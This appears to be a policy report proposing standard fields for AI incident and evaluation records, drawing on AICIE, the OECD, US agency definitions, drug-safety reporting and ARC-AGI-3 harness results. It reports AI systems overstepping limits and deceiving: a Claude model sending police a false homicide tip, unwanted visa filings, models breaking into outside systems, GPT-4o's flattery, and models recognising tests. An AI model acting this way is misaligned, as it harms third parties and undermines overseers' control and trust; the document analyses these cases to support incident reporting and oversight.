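| Steps to reproduce | Block the practice form, leave web access on | None |
| Additional information | Found in a review of transcripts; officials told in October; no application processed | Software cannot sort or search these reliably |

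AICIE captures the outline well. A reader learns that an autonomous system made by Anthropic did something unwanted to a government body during research. Unlike any of the American reporting laws, AICIE has a separate field for the model's autonomy.

Most of the losses are in the last row, where a box for miscellaneous remarks records when Anthropic found the applications, whom it told, and what stopped the applications from doing damage, along with anything else that did not fit. The record also has no field for the model's instructions, and without them nobody can judge whether the model went beyond what it was told to do. The most useful sentence for another developer checking its own test environments is under "steps to reproduce", which is optional.

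### Dates

The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows why an incident record needs more than one date. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The department flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation.

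Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police nine or ten days after that, and published its account on 9 October. The department complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", but almost all of that delay was in detection. Better monitoring could have saved up to 72 days, while notifying outsiders faster could have saved ten at most. A record that holds only the date of the event, as AICIE's does, shows neither delay. If a record adds the date of notification but omits detection, readers can see a gap of nearly 12 weeks but can't tell which part of the process to fix.

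The date of notification also needs a definition. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch and the BBC put it on 7 October, while Anthropic's report says the company shared its finding on 8 October, after completing its technical review. Both may be true, because TechCrunch also describes a meeting on 8 October. Defining notification as first contact would remove the ambiguity and discourage companies from waiting for a finished review.

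Time zones can also make records harder to match. AICIE specifies the date in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is four hours ahead of Philadelphia in summer. Assuming the department's timestamp is local, the tip arrived at 3:27 a.m. UTC on 19 July. An AICIE record would therefore have a different date from the police file, and a search by date could miss the match. UTC is still the right choice for an international exchange, but the record should also include the full time and its offset from UTC.

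### Severity and loss of control

AICIE's severity list has no separate value for the worst events. Its five values are serious hazard, hazard, incident, serious incident and a second "incident". The OECD's list has "disaster" where AICIE repeats "incident", and ETSI defines an AI disaster in Part 1, so the repetition is almost certainly a copying error.

The lack of a near-miss value originates with the OECD, whose closest term is "hazard", an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The term covers both near misses and flaws that someone noticed in a design review and that have never affected anyone, so a count of hazards would combine the two.

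The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, which use "super intelligence" to mean AI, define a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Under the OECD's terms, the event narrowly avoided would be harm rather than a loss of control. The visa filings were probably a completed control incident but at most a near miss for harm. A single severity field can't record both, so an incident record needs separate fields for control and harm.

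The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. A control incident can also fall outside cybersecurity, for instance when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it should have left alone.

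AICIE has no field value for an AI system that was the target, such as a model whose weights were stolen. While drafting, ETSI concluded that people working on AI safety and AI security need different information, and its series assigns security to a separate container, Part 3. This separation may suit each group, but it would split an event like the Hugging Face breach across two files. A field with the values "source", "target" and "both" would keep the event in one file.

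Deciding whether an action was "uninstructed" can be difficult. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had barred the Philadelphia model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. Anthropic admitted that these orders did not forbid submitting forms in general, and that the task was to perform actions on whatever page came up. Someone could argue that the model did as it was told. The agencies' definition includes breaches of implicit limits, and most people would think "don't lie to the police about a murder" is one, but the case is less clear than it first appears. The record should include the task and the limits as the operator wrote them, so readers can check the classification.

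There is no agreed scale for how severe an incident is. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to establish severity scoring before an incident occurs, but list severity scores among their own areas for future work. Their definition mentions only general factors, such as what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people, also lists incident information sharing as future work. Until a common scale exists, each laboratory will presumably invent its own.

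Even with a common scale, organisations would score the same incident differently. Anthropic considers that its form submissions and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", but the Philadelphia police, whose systems showed no sign of a breach, stressed the seriousness of an AI system posing as someone with knowledge of a homicide. It seems better to record the facts behind a score, such as injuries, losses and unauthorised access, and let each recipient apply its own scale. A developer can add a score if it names the scale.

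### First reports and corrections

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

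The company was right to publish without waiting for the larger search, but anyone who stored the July report now has an incomplete account and needs to know that there is a newer one.

AICIE gives recipients no way to tell whether a second record corrects the first or reports a new incident. Its version field refers to the specification, not to the report, and the container has no field for the incident identifier that ETSI defines in Part 1. Part 1 also defines a supplement that adds information to an existing record, but without the identifier, a recipient can't match the supplement to that record. A company that corrected the number of visa applications from 20 to 21 would have to send a second record, and the recipient might reasonably add the two and count 41.

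The July search also shows why a record should say how the developer found the incident and how much it searched. Finding no other cases is weak evidence after a search of 141,000 transcripts and much stronger evidence after a search of 481 million, although both searches relied on an AI system to recognise the problem. All four cases arose in tests built by the same partner. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, while their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The cases need four records that identify the same cause, so that a reader can see how many break-ins occurred and that one mistake led to them all.

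### How drug-safety reports handle this

Drug companies and regulators solved several of these problems years ago. They exchange reports of suspected side effects in a format called E2B(R3), which regulators in the EU, the United States and Japan accept. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, maintains the format.

A valid case needs a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. This list is shorter than AICIE's, but it includes the product. Where a value is missing, the sender can give a reason, for example that it asked and nobody knew, or that it masked the value for privacy. AI records would benefit from the same practice. In the visa record, Anthropic could then enter "withheld at the agency's request", which is much more informative than a blank.

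The sender records the reaction in the reporter's own words, then adds a code from MedDRA, a medical dictionary with tens of thousands of terms, and the dictionary's version. A patient's "pounding head" stays in the record next to the code for headache. If the dictionary changes, someone can recode the case from the original words. Keeping the original words alongside the code is a good answer to the objection that AI categories go out of date too quickly to be worth standardising.

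E2B(R3) also has the sender answer yes or no to a list of criteria instead of giving a single severity score. The criteria include whether the reaction caused death, threatened life, or led to or prolonged a stay in hospital. Companies that disagree about whether a reaction was "severe" will usually agree about whether the patient went to hospital.

Each case keeps one worldwide identifier, however many organisations pass it on. A follow-up repeats the whole case under that identifier and gives the date of the latest information. Separate flags mark amendments and withdrawals. Senders also list any other identifiers the case has had. Duplicates can still occur because a patient and a doctor may report the same reaction to two companies that don't know about each other's reports, so regulators still have to look for those pairs.

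E2B spread largely because of legal requirements. Drug companies have to report serious reactions, typically within 15 days, and several regulators want the same cases, so a common format saves the companies money. Even so, the EU made E2B(R3) compulsory only in June 2022, roughly a decade after the ICH agreed on it, partly because regulators had to rebuild their own systems first. None of the AI reporting regimes requires AICIE, so its sponsors have little reason to expect it to spread faster on merit alone.

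Requiring drug companies to report side effects has not fixed the first step, which depends on a doctor or patient noticing a side effect and reporting it. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. A reporting duty might yield more from AI developers, because they can search their own transcripts, whereas drug companies have no such access to patients' lives. But harms that happen out of the developer's sight will probably be under-reported too.

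MedDRA would be a bad model to copy at this stage. Medicine had names for most reactions long before anyone computerised them, and drug companies employed trained people to do the coding. AI has no such vocabulary and few people trained to classify incidents. Code lists should be short and used only for fields that somebody intends to count.

### A core record

The 15 fields below combine parts of the OECD framework, AICIE, the US agencies' definitions, the reporting laws and E2B(R3). No standards body has adopted this set. The fields form the part of the record that every recipient can use. Details that only one authority needs, such as the EU's product identifier, can go in an attachment.

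| Field | Content | Main origin | Visa case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier and revision | Fixed identifier, revision number, what changed | ICH | First revision |
| 2. Reporter | Organisation, contact, relationship to the system | OECD | Anthropic, developer |
| 3. System | Developer, exact model version, tools and permissions | OECD, extended for agents | Claude with web access; version from the logs |
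| 4. Account | What happened, in plain words, and how many times | OECD | 20 incomplete applications |
| 5. Setting | Test, internal use or public deployment | California | Test |
| 6. Task and limits | What the operator asked for and prohibited, verbatim | US agencies | From the test's instructions |
| 7. Role of the AI system | Source, target or both | US agencies | Source |
| 8. Control | Control incident, near miss or neither | US agencies | Control incident |
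| 9. Harm | Harm, near miss or neither; yes or no for death, injury, damage, infrastructure, rights and unauthorised access | OECD, ICH | Near miss; "no" throughout |
| 10. Affected parties | Who, how many and in which country | OECD | State Department, United States |
| 11. Occurrence | First and last times, with offset from UTC | AICIE, extended | May to August 2026 |
| 12. Detection | When, by whom, by what method, and when the developer learned its model was involved | Philadelphia case, EU Code | Review of transcripts; date from Anthropic |
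| 13. Notification | Each party told, and the time of first contact | Philadelphia case | US officials, early October |
| 14. Cause and safeguards | Known or suspected cause, related incidents, what prevented worse | EU Code | Practice form failed to load; the department processed nothing |
| 15. Response and evidence | Changes made, logs kept and who holds them | OECD, GovAI | Live web access off for internal tests; Anthropic holds the transcripts |

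A first report should require only fields 1 to 4 and whichever times the reporter knows. Every other field should accept "not yet known", "unknown" or "withheld", and a reporter who enters "withheld" should give a reason. Fields 5, 7 and 8, the relationship in field 2, and the answers in field 9 take their values from code lists. Each list needs a written definition and a version number. Everything else is text, a name or a time.

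Careful people may still disagree about some entries. In field 8 for the Philadelphia tip, one person might see a control incident and another a badly written instruction that the model followed. Field 6 contains the instruction, so a third person can read it and decide.

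## Write the evaluation record

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The two scores come from different harnesses, both run by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test. Faisal (2026) reports both scores in *ARC Prize 2026* and adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2% to GPT-6.2's 70.3%. ARC Prize's summary table has GPT-6.2 ahead, with 100.00% to 97.72%, but doesn't list the harness used for either score. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on which set of scores a reader uses.

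The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features built by the model's own developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. OpenAI made the case for such a setup in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two features switched on. OpenAI had an obvious motive to prefer the harness with the higher score, but its customers can use the same features, so the higher score is relevant to them.

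ARC Prize now publishes both scores because one shows how models compare under identical conditions and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's results for an earlier model, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, show that an evaluation record needs more than the name of the harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
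|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores for this model, 62.7% and 99.9%, compare maximum effort on one harness with high effort on the other. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. Oddly, the model also scored higher on the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This could be a real effect or chance, and nobody can tell from the table because ARC Prize uses a single run.

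### Could the gap be chance?

A test is a sample of the tasks somebody could have set, so its score has a margin of error. Suppose a model solves 70% of 200 independent tasks. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points, so the model's true rate is probably between 64% and 76%. A gap of 30 points between two setups is nearly five times that margin. The margin would reach 30 points only if the test had about nine tasks.

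The margin depends on the tasks being independent. Suppose the 200 tasks are 20 groups of ten near-copies, and a model that solves one task in a group solves them all. The test then yields only 20 independent results, and the margin grows to 20 points. A record that gives the number of tasks without showing how they are related can make a score look far more precise than it is.

The 6-point margin can't be applied directly to ARC-AGI-3, because its score depends on how many actions a model takes, not just on how many games it solves. At the test's launch, The Decoder gave the formula for each level as (human actions / AI actions)², with a cap of 1 and more weight on later levels. A model that finished every level but took 20% more actions than the human baseline would score 1/1.2², or about 69%. If the weights are ignored, a model that matched the humans on 70% of the levels and failed the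 rest would score about the same. A reader could distinguish these two models only if the record included the results for each level.

The gap between the harnesses is still unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared for both versions of Astra, at every level of effort in the table, and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Faisal reports scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

### The parts of a record

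Every Eval Ever, the public format from Batzner and colleagues, stores each run of a test as one JSON file. In the first part, which covers the source, one field records whether the results came from an actual run or were copied from a paper or leaderboard. Another records whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party, or the contributor of the record. The value for a contributor is "self", which a hurried reader could take to mean the developer.

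The model's entry includes its name and how the evaluator accessed it, either through a company's hosted service or with software on the evaluator's own machines. The access method matters because the same model can give different answers when different providers run it. The record then lists the settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the answers) and the number of samples. The evaluator marks any unknown setting as missing instead of filling in the usual default, because a reader would take that guess for a fact.

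The entry for the metric includes its type, range and direction, but tools can calculate a metric with the same name differently. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Software calculates it as e^(L/N), where L is the model's total error and N is the length of the text. One widely used script measures length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, while another common setup measures it in words. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 with the first and 8.79 with the second, from the same total error. The ratio of the logarithms, ln 8.79 / ln 5.47 ≈ 1.28, is the number of tokens per word in the text. A researcher who compared a compressed model's 5.47 with a rival's 8.79 could report an improvement that came entirely from the different units of length.

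The format also has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals. An optional companion file can hold the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the score for each test item. For an agent, it can also hold every tool call.

Every run gets its own random identifier, so two conflicting results for the same model can both stay in the repository. Nobody can alter a record once it is accepted, so its contributors have to publish a correction or a retraction instead. This handles revisions much better than AICIE does. But duplicates also stay, and whoever analyses the data has to find them.

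Laboratory medicine had a similar problem with test names. LOINC, a code system that many hospitals use, identifies a laboratory test by the substance, the property measured, the timing, the specimen, the type of scale and, where it matters, the method. Glucose measured by mass and glucose measured by number of molecules have different codes, so software can catch a mix-up between American and British units. An AI benchmark name such as "MMLU" roughly identifies the questions but leaves out almost everything a laboratory would call the method.

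### Inspect logs and converters

Few evaluators will retype their results into a new format, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three common harnesses: HELM from Stanford University, lm-eval-harness from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute.

Inspect writes a log file for each run, either as JSON or in a compressed format. The log begins with a status, which shows whether the run finished, failed or stopped early. The task, dataset, model and code version come next, followed by the plan, which contains the steps the harness took the model through and the settings for generating answers. The log also has the overall scores, the tokens used and any error. The longest part is the list of samples, with the full conversation, tool calls and score for each item. If an agent stopped because it ran out of time or tokens, the sample shows that too.

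An Inspect log therefore records a run in detail, not just its scores. It is worth keeping but awkward to exchange, because it can be very large, may contain secret test questions and has a different layout from other harnesses' logs. A converter turns it into one short file for the run and, where the log has the data, a second file with one line per item. Contributors can check the files on their own computers. On submission, a program checks them again for missing fields, wrong data types and values that are not permitted, a check that ETSI's broken schemas would have failed.

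By 4 May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agent tests or failed attempts. For a university or a small regulator, reusing these results may be the only affordable option.

Common files also make it easier to find out why two results disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models, converted the official and new results, and compared them item by item. They found three quite different problems:

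- On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had used different examples. Both followed the same recipe, but software that prepared the data had changed the order of the rows.
- On a reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia model were empty and scored zero. The new answers had text in them and scored slightly above zero.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the answers.

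Averages alone would have made all three look like the same failure to reproduce a score. The first needs a fixed list of examples, the second a repair to how the model was served, and the third only a margin of error. The comparison doesn't always reveal the cause, because no converter can restore details of how the model ran if the original evaluator didn't keep them.

### What evaluators leave out

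Most of the useful fields in the repository are empty. Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight and found the model's name in 100% of the results, but the temperature in only 23%, the service that ran the model in 27%, and the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate in 30%. The gaps are larger when every result counts equally, with the service missing or unknown in 98%.

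Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined the gaps more closely. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and built a public tool that combines Every Eval Ever's results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. (The abstract counts 10 interviews and 101,843 results, and the body 12 and 101,955.)

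The tool replaces a bare benchmark name with a path of up to five levels. For example, for GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH, the path leads to MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then to its advanced questions and finally to accuracy as the metric. The path has no level for the harness, so GPT-6.2's scores of 100% and 70.3% would share one path. The tool would have to separate them by their settings, which it can do only if someone reported the settings.

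Reuel and colleagues set a low bar for reproducibility: a record had to include the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for an agent. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. The plan and limits were missing for every agent. Inspect logs both, so the information probably often exists but is lost when someone publishes the score without the log.

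When a developer and an independent evaluator had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the independent entries. The zero is somewhat suspicious, because the collection software may have missed settings that a developer put in a footnote. Some services also don't let users set a temperature for reasoning models, and a setting that doesn't apply should not count as a gap. But a setting in a footnote is of little use to software comparing 100,000 results.

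The benchmarks are no better documented. The median benchmark had about three (10.7%) of the 28 fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had used the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the results differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for a test with 50 questions as for one with 5,000.

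A well-designed evaluation format is necessary, but an organization can have one without using it fully, as the American hospitals did with their software. If the aim is exchange, the completeness of each file matters as well as the number of files in the repository.

### Why the individual answers matter

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-Level Benchmark Data* that averages are too coarse to show whether a test measures what it is meant to. Their repository, OpenEval, holds about 10 million responses to 155,000 test items, or roughly 65 per item. With that many responses per item, a researcher can spot questions that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right, which often means the answer key is wrong.

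Individual results also make comparisons more precise. Suppose model A solves 140 of 200 tasks and model B solves 152, a difference of 6 points. From the totals alone, the 95% margin on the difference is almost 9 points, so B's lead could be luck. Now suppose the individual results show that B solved 16 tasks that A failed, and A solved only 4 that B failed. The other 180 tasks had the same outcome for both models, so they don't help determine which is better. Without either developer rerunning the evaluation, the margin can be recalculated from the 20 tasks where the outcomes differed. It falls to about 4 points, and B's lead looks real.

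Batzner and colleagues used item results to estimate how hard each question is. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher. They found that the examples in Wordle Arena, a word-puzzle test, were generally harder and more varied than the science questions in GPQA Diamond. As models improve, GPQA may therefore go quickly from difficult to useless, while the puzzles may still distinguish good models from better ones.

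Published questions can end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators who need to keep their questions secret can instead share a hash of each one, a short code calculated from its text, along with its score. Two evaluators with the same questions can then match their results. Batzner and colleagues matched items this way in their HELM comparison, and the lack of any overlap exposed the product-matching test.

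### Tests of dangerous knowledge

Regulators most want to know whether a model's score on a test of chemical or biological knowledge is alarming, and they can't judge that from the score alone, even if it is perfectly reproducible. If a model gets 60% on questions about laboratory work with viruses, they also need to know how specialists do on the same questions and whether the questions cover the steps that stop an amateur.

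Under the STREAM reporting standard, a developer provides this context by explaining which threat the test addresses, what score would cause concern, how the test works, who graded the answers, which version of the model was tested, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. The developer also reports the uncertainty and a human baseline, and explains how it reached its conclusion about risk. The testers' effort is especially important to report because a model that refuses most of the questions can get a low score whatever it knows.

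An exchange that handles dangerous-capability tests needs both Every Eval Ever and STREAM. Every Eval Ever supplies the machine-readable record. STREAM is a checklist for people who write and read reports, and software can't do much with it, so its explanations should go in an attachment to that record.

### What agent tests add

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and decides when to stop. Batzner and colleagues looked at results from CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific work. Switching from a scaffold called CORE-Agent to Claude Code cut the cost for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1, but substantially raised the accuracy of one and lowered that of the other. The record has to identify the scaffold because nobody can correct for it by adding or subtracting a standard number of points.

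*Tools.* ARC Prize leaves web search and code execution off unless the configuration file declares them. It also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. The model wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of model and tools, which is sensible because the human players had no such help. A record should list each tool and state both the intended and the actual internet access, since the two differed in the tests where Claude models got into outside systems.

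*Time and token budgets.* Evaluators should record the limit, the amount used and which tasks hit the limit, because running out of tokens is a different failure from being unable to do the task. They should record the limit even if a written policy states one, because the policy may not match the run. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but the costs it published for GPT-6 Astra range from about $17,000 to $50,000. Cost is also a poor measure of effort. On the standard harness, the run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while the run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%.

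*Attempts.* If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task and gets five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller, but it can still be larger than the difference between two generations of models. It also matters whether automatic checks or an evaluator with the answer key picked the winning attempt, because only the automatic checks can do this in ordinary use.

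During an evaluation, an engineer may restart a stuck agent, answer its question or fix a broken login. This help is reasonable, but the score then partly reflects the engineer's work. The record needs to include the number of interventions and a short description of them, or an explicit "none" if nobody intervened.

*Recognising the test.* A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. Reuel and colleagues include awareness of testing among the issues evaluators should address before a run. After the run, the record should state whether anyone looked for signs of it, how they looked, and in how many runs they found them. "None found" is weak evidence if the evaluator could search only part of the reasoning. For instance, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra carries between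 moves with the Provider Adapter, so this check is hardest in the harness with the best scores.

### A minimum evaluation record

The 14 fields below draw on Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards, Inspect and STREAM, with additions for agents. The example covers GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, which would need a separate record for each harness.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier and revision | Fixed identifier for the run; any correction or retraction | Two records, one per harness |
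| 2. Evaluator | Who ran the test, relationship to the developer, whether the score is copied | ARC Prize, independent, own run |
| 3. Model | Exact version, safeguards on or off, service or software that ran it | GPT-6 Astra; exact version from the evaluator |
| 4. Test | Name, version, subset, number of items and how they are grouped | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set |
| 5. Harness | Name, version, scaffold, what carries over between steps | Standard: the model's notes. Adapter: hidden reasoning and compacted conversation |
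| 6. Settings | Prompt, reasoning effort, temperature, maximum output | Maximum effort; token limits in the configuration file |
| 7. Metric | Formula, direction and range | Action efficiency against a human baseline; 0 to 100%, higher is better |
| 8. Result | Score, number of runs, margin of error and its method | Standard 62.7%, adapter 98.6%; one run each |
| 9. Item results | Score for each item, with its text or a hash | Score for each level, with a link to the replay |
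| 10. Tools | Each tool and permission; intended and actual internet access | The game's own controls |
| 11. Budget | Limits, amounts used, items that hit a limit | $26,098 and $17,332 spent |
| 12. Attempts | Number per item, and who or what chose the one that counts | Number allowed per game |
| 13. Human help | Each intervention, or "none" | Entry from the evaluator |
| 14. Test recognition | Method of checking, number of runs with signs | Adapter: hidden reasoning not visible to the evaluator |

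Fields 1 to 8 apply to every test, and fields 10 to 14 apply to tests of agents. Field 9 should be filled in wherever the test's owner allows it. As in an incident record, any blank field should be marked unknown, withheld or not applicable.

Requiring all of these fields would exclude most existing results, which is why Batzner and colleagues accept partial records. A better rule is to accept incomplete records but leave them out of rankings until fields 3 to 8 are known. Developers who want their model ranked would then have a reason to supply missing details such as the temperature.

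Fields 3 and 10 should use the same wording as the incident record for the model version and its tools. When an agent causes harm, an investigator will want to know how the same version scored with the same tools, and those scores will be much harder to find if two teams describe the version and tools differently.

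## Give models, agents and incidents identifiers that match

Matching two reports of the same event can be as hard as matching a model's test results to its later incidents. American hospitals have exchanged records for decades without a shared number for each patient. Given their error rates, matching AI records by name and date is risky.

### Matching patients without a number

Since fiscal 1999, the annual health spending bills have barred the US health department from spending money to adopt a national patient identifier, according to Patient ID Now (2025), a coalition that wants the ban lifted. Opponents feared that a single government number would expose people's medical histories. The House left the ban out of its bills for fiscal 2020 to 2023, but the ban survived, and AMIA (2026), the medical informatics association, reports that in April 2026 the coalition was still asking Congress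 to drop it.

Hospitals therefore compare names, birth dates, sex and addresses. GAO's *Health Information Technology* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office based on interviews with 37 stakeholders, describes how these comparisons go wrong. Patients give nicknames or move house. Newborns' records keep a temporary name after the parents choose a real one, and twins share a birth date and an address. When a Social Security number is missing, one clinic fills the field with nines and another with zeros.

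These mistakes can make software link records from two different people or fail to link records that belong to the same person. GAO cites a case in which staff did not resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest because they were following somebody else's do-not-resuscitate order. A missed link can hide an allergy or lead a doctor to repeat a test. GAO also cites a 2014 study in which organisations exchanging records accurately matched as few as 50% of them.

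In *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching to advance patient identification*, Grannis, Williams and colleagues (2022) measured patient matching more carefully, using 47 million patient registrations from Indiana. They compared two algorithms. The conventional one scored how similar two records were, field by field, and declared a match if the total passed a threshold. The other also looked patients up in credit and government files, which include people's past names and addresses. Reviewers then checked 30,000 pairs of records by hand.

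| | Conventional | With outside files |
|---|---|---|
| True matches found | 63.7% | 93.5% |
| Declared matches that were correct | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Distinct people counted | 20.7 million | 15.1 million |

The conventional algorithm almost never linked records of different people, but it missed over a third of the true matches and so counted 37% more people in the same files. The comparison may slightly favor the other algorithm, because the reviewers could see the outside files too. Even with 99.95% of its matches correct, the conventional algorithm would have wrongly linked about 54,000 of the 108.3 million pairs it matched.

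Better data entry also helps. In 2017, 23 healthcare providers in Texas agreed on how their staff should write names and addresses. Three of the hospitals told GAO that, by their own estimates, the manual work of resolving matches fell by about 90%. The measure was simple and did not need an act of Congress.

### Fifty million pairs

Suppose a shared AI database holds 10,000 incident reports without common identifiers. To find the duplicates, software has to compare every report with every other:

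10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

If the software wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million, it will make about 50 false matches among 10,000 reports. With 100,000 reports, there would be about 5 billion pairs and 5,000 false matches. A single false match can also merge whole groups of reports. If six reports describe one event and four describe another, one false match between the groups can make all ten appear to describe the same event.

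The usual remedy is to compare only records that have something in common. The Indiana registrations form about 1.1 quadrillion possible pairs, and Grannis and colleagues drew most of their candidates from 324 million that agreed on details such as surname and birth date. An AI database could compare only reports that name the same developer and month. Fifty groups of 200 reports would form just under a million pairs. The reports in each group would resemble each other more, so the error rate per pair would rise. If a report named the wrong developer, the database would never compare it with its duplicate.

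Failing to match reports distorts the totals in the other direction. A developer may report an event to Brussels and to California, the victim may complain to the police, a newspaper may cover it and a researcher may submit it to a public database. A naive count would treat that one event as five incidents. If developer A has ten incidents that each reach all five channels, and developer B has 30 that each reach only one, the totals are 50 for A and 30 for B. A looks worse although B had three times as many incidents. Totals are inflated most for companies that report diligently or attract journalists.

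When two reports appear to describe the same incident, an exchange should keep both and link them, recording who made the link and why. A duplicate is usually easier to fix than a false merge, which can hide the only account of a separate failure. Anyone who later finds that the reports describe different incidents can remove the link without losing either report.

### What a model's name leaves out

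AI record-keepers have a big advantage over hospitals because models have no medical privacy. The objection that stopped the patient identifier therefore doesn't apply, although developers do have trade secrets. The difficulty is deciding what should get an identifier.

A product name is too broad to identify the version of a model involved in an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days after finding that it had made the model excessively flattering. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. A public, dated history of versions would help match an incident to the version in use at the time, but not in every case, because companies often give an update to some users before others. The exact version has to come from the developer's own log.

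Unreleased models may have no public name. Developers save many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test some that they never release. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, so checkpoints need identifiers too. A developer can give each one a meaningless number and add a "released as" entry if it becomes a product. Without that entry, an incident in testing won't appear in the product's history.

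Developers could also publish a hash of the model's weights, which would let two parties confirm that they have the same file without showing it to each other. But changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so a compressed copy of a model would have a completely different hash from the original, even if the two behaved almost identically. The record still needs a "derived from" field to show that they are related.

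Two companies can build very different agents on the same model, so each agent needs an identifier for its configuration as well as one for the model version. The deployer should issue the configuration identifier, since it chose the tools and wrote the instructions. Many deployers include the current date in an agent's instructions, so a hash of the full text would change every day even if the configuration stayed the same. The identifier should refer to the template, before the date is filled in.

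The hardest case is an agent whose operator nobody knows. A website's owner sees an internet address, perhaps an account name, and what the agent did. An operator could have its agent present a signed session number to every site it visits, which would make GovAI's call for better attribution much easier to meet. This would work for agents that stay within their limits, but an agent that has escaped a test environment may never present the number, and anyone running an open-weight model can remove it.

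Investigators would then have to match records by time, target and action, much as hospitals match patient records by name and birth date. In the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a developer with complete transcripts could search for a submission to the department's web form at the minute the tip arrived. But the police would first have to guess which developer to ask, and a developer that had deleted its logs could not answer. Until someone finds a match, the record should list a suspected operator in a separate field, so that software doesn't treat a guess as a confirmed identification.

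### Who should issue the numbers

The simplest scheme is a central register in which one office numbers everything. The office can check for duplicates before it issues a number, but it has to keep up with the reports, and everyone depends on its budget. If developers issue their own numbers, they can do so immediately and cover models that outsiders don't know exist. This scheme is less suitable for incidents, because an outsider who finds one would need the developer's cooperation to get a number for it. Two developers might also give the same number to different incidents.

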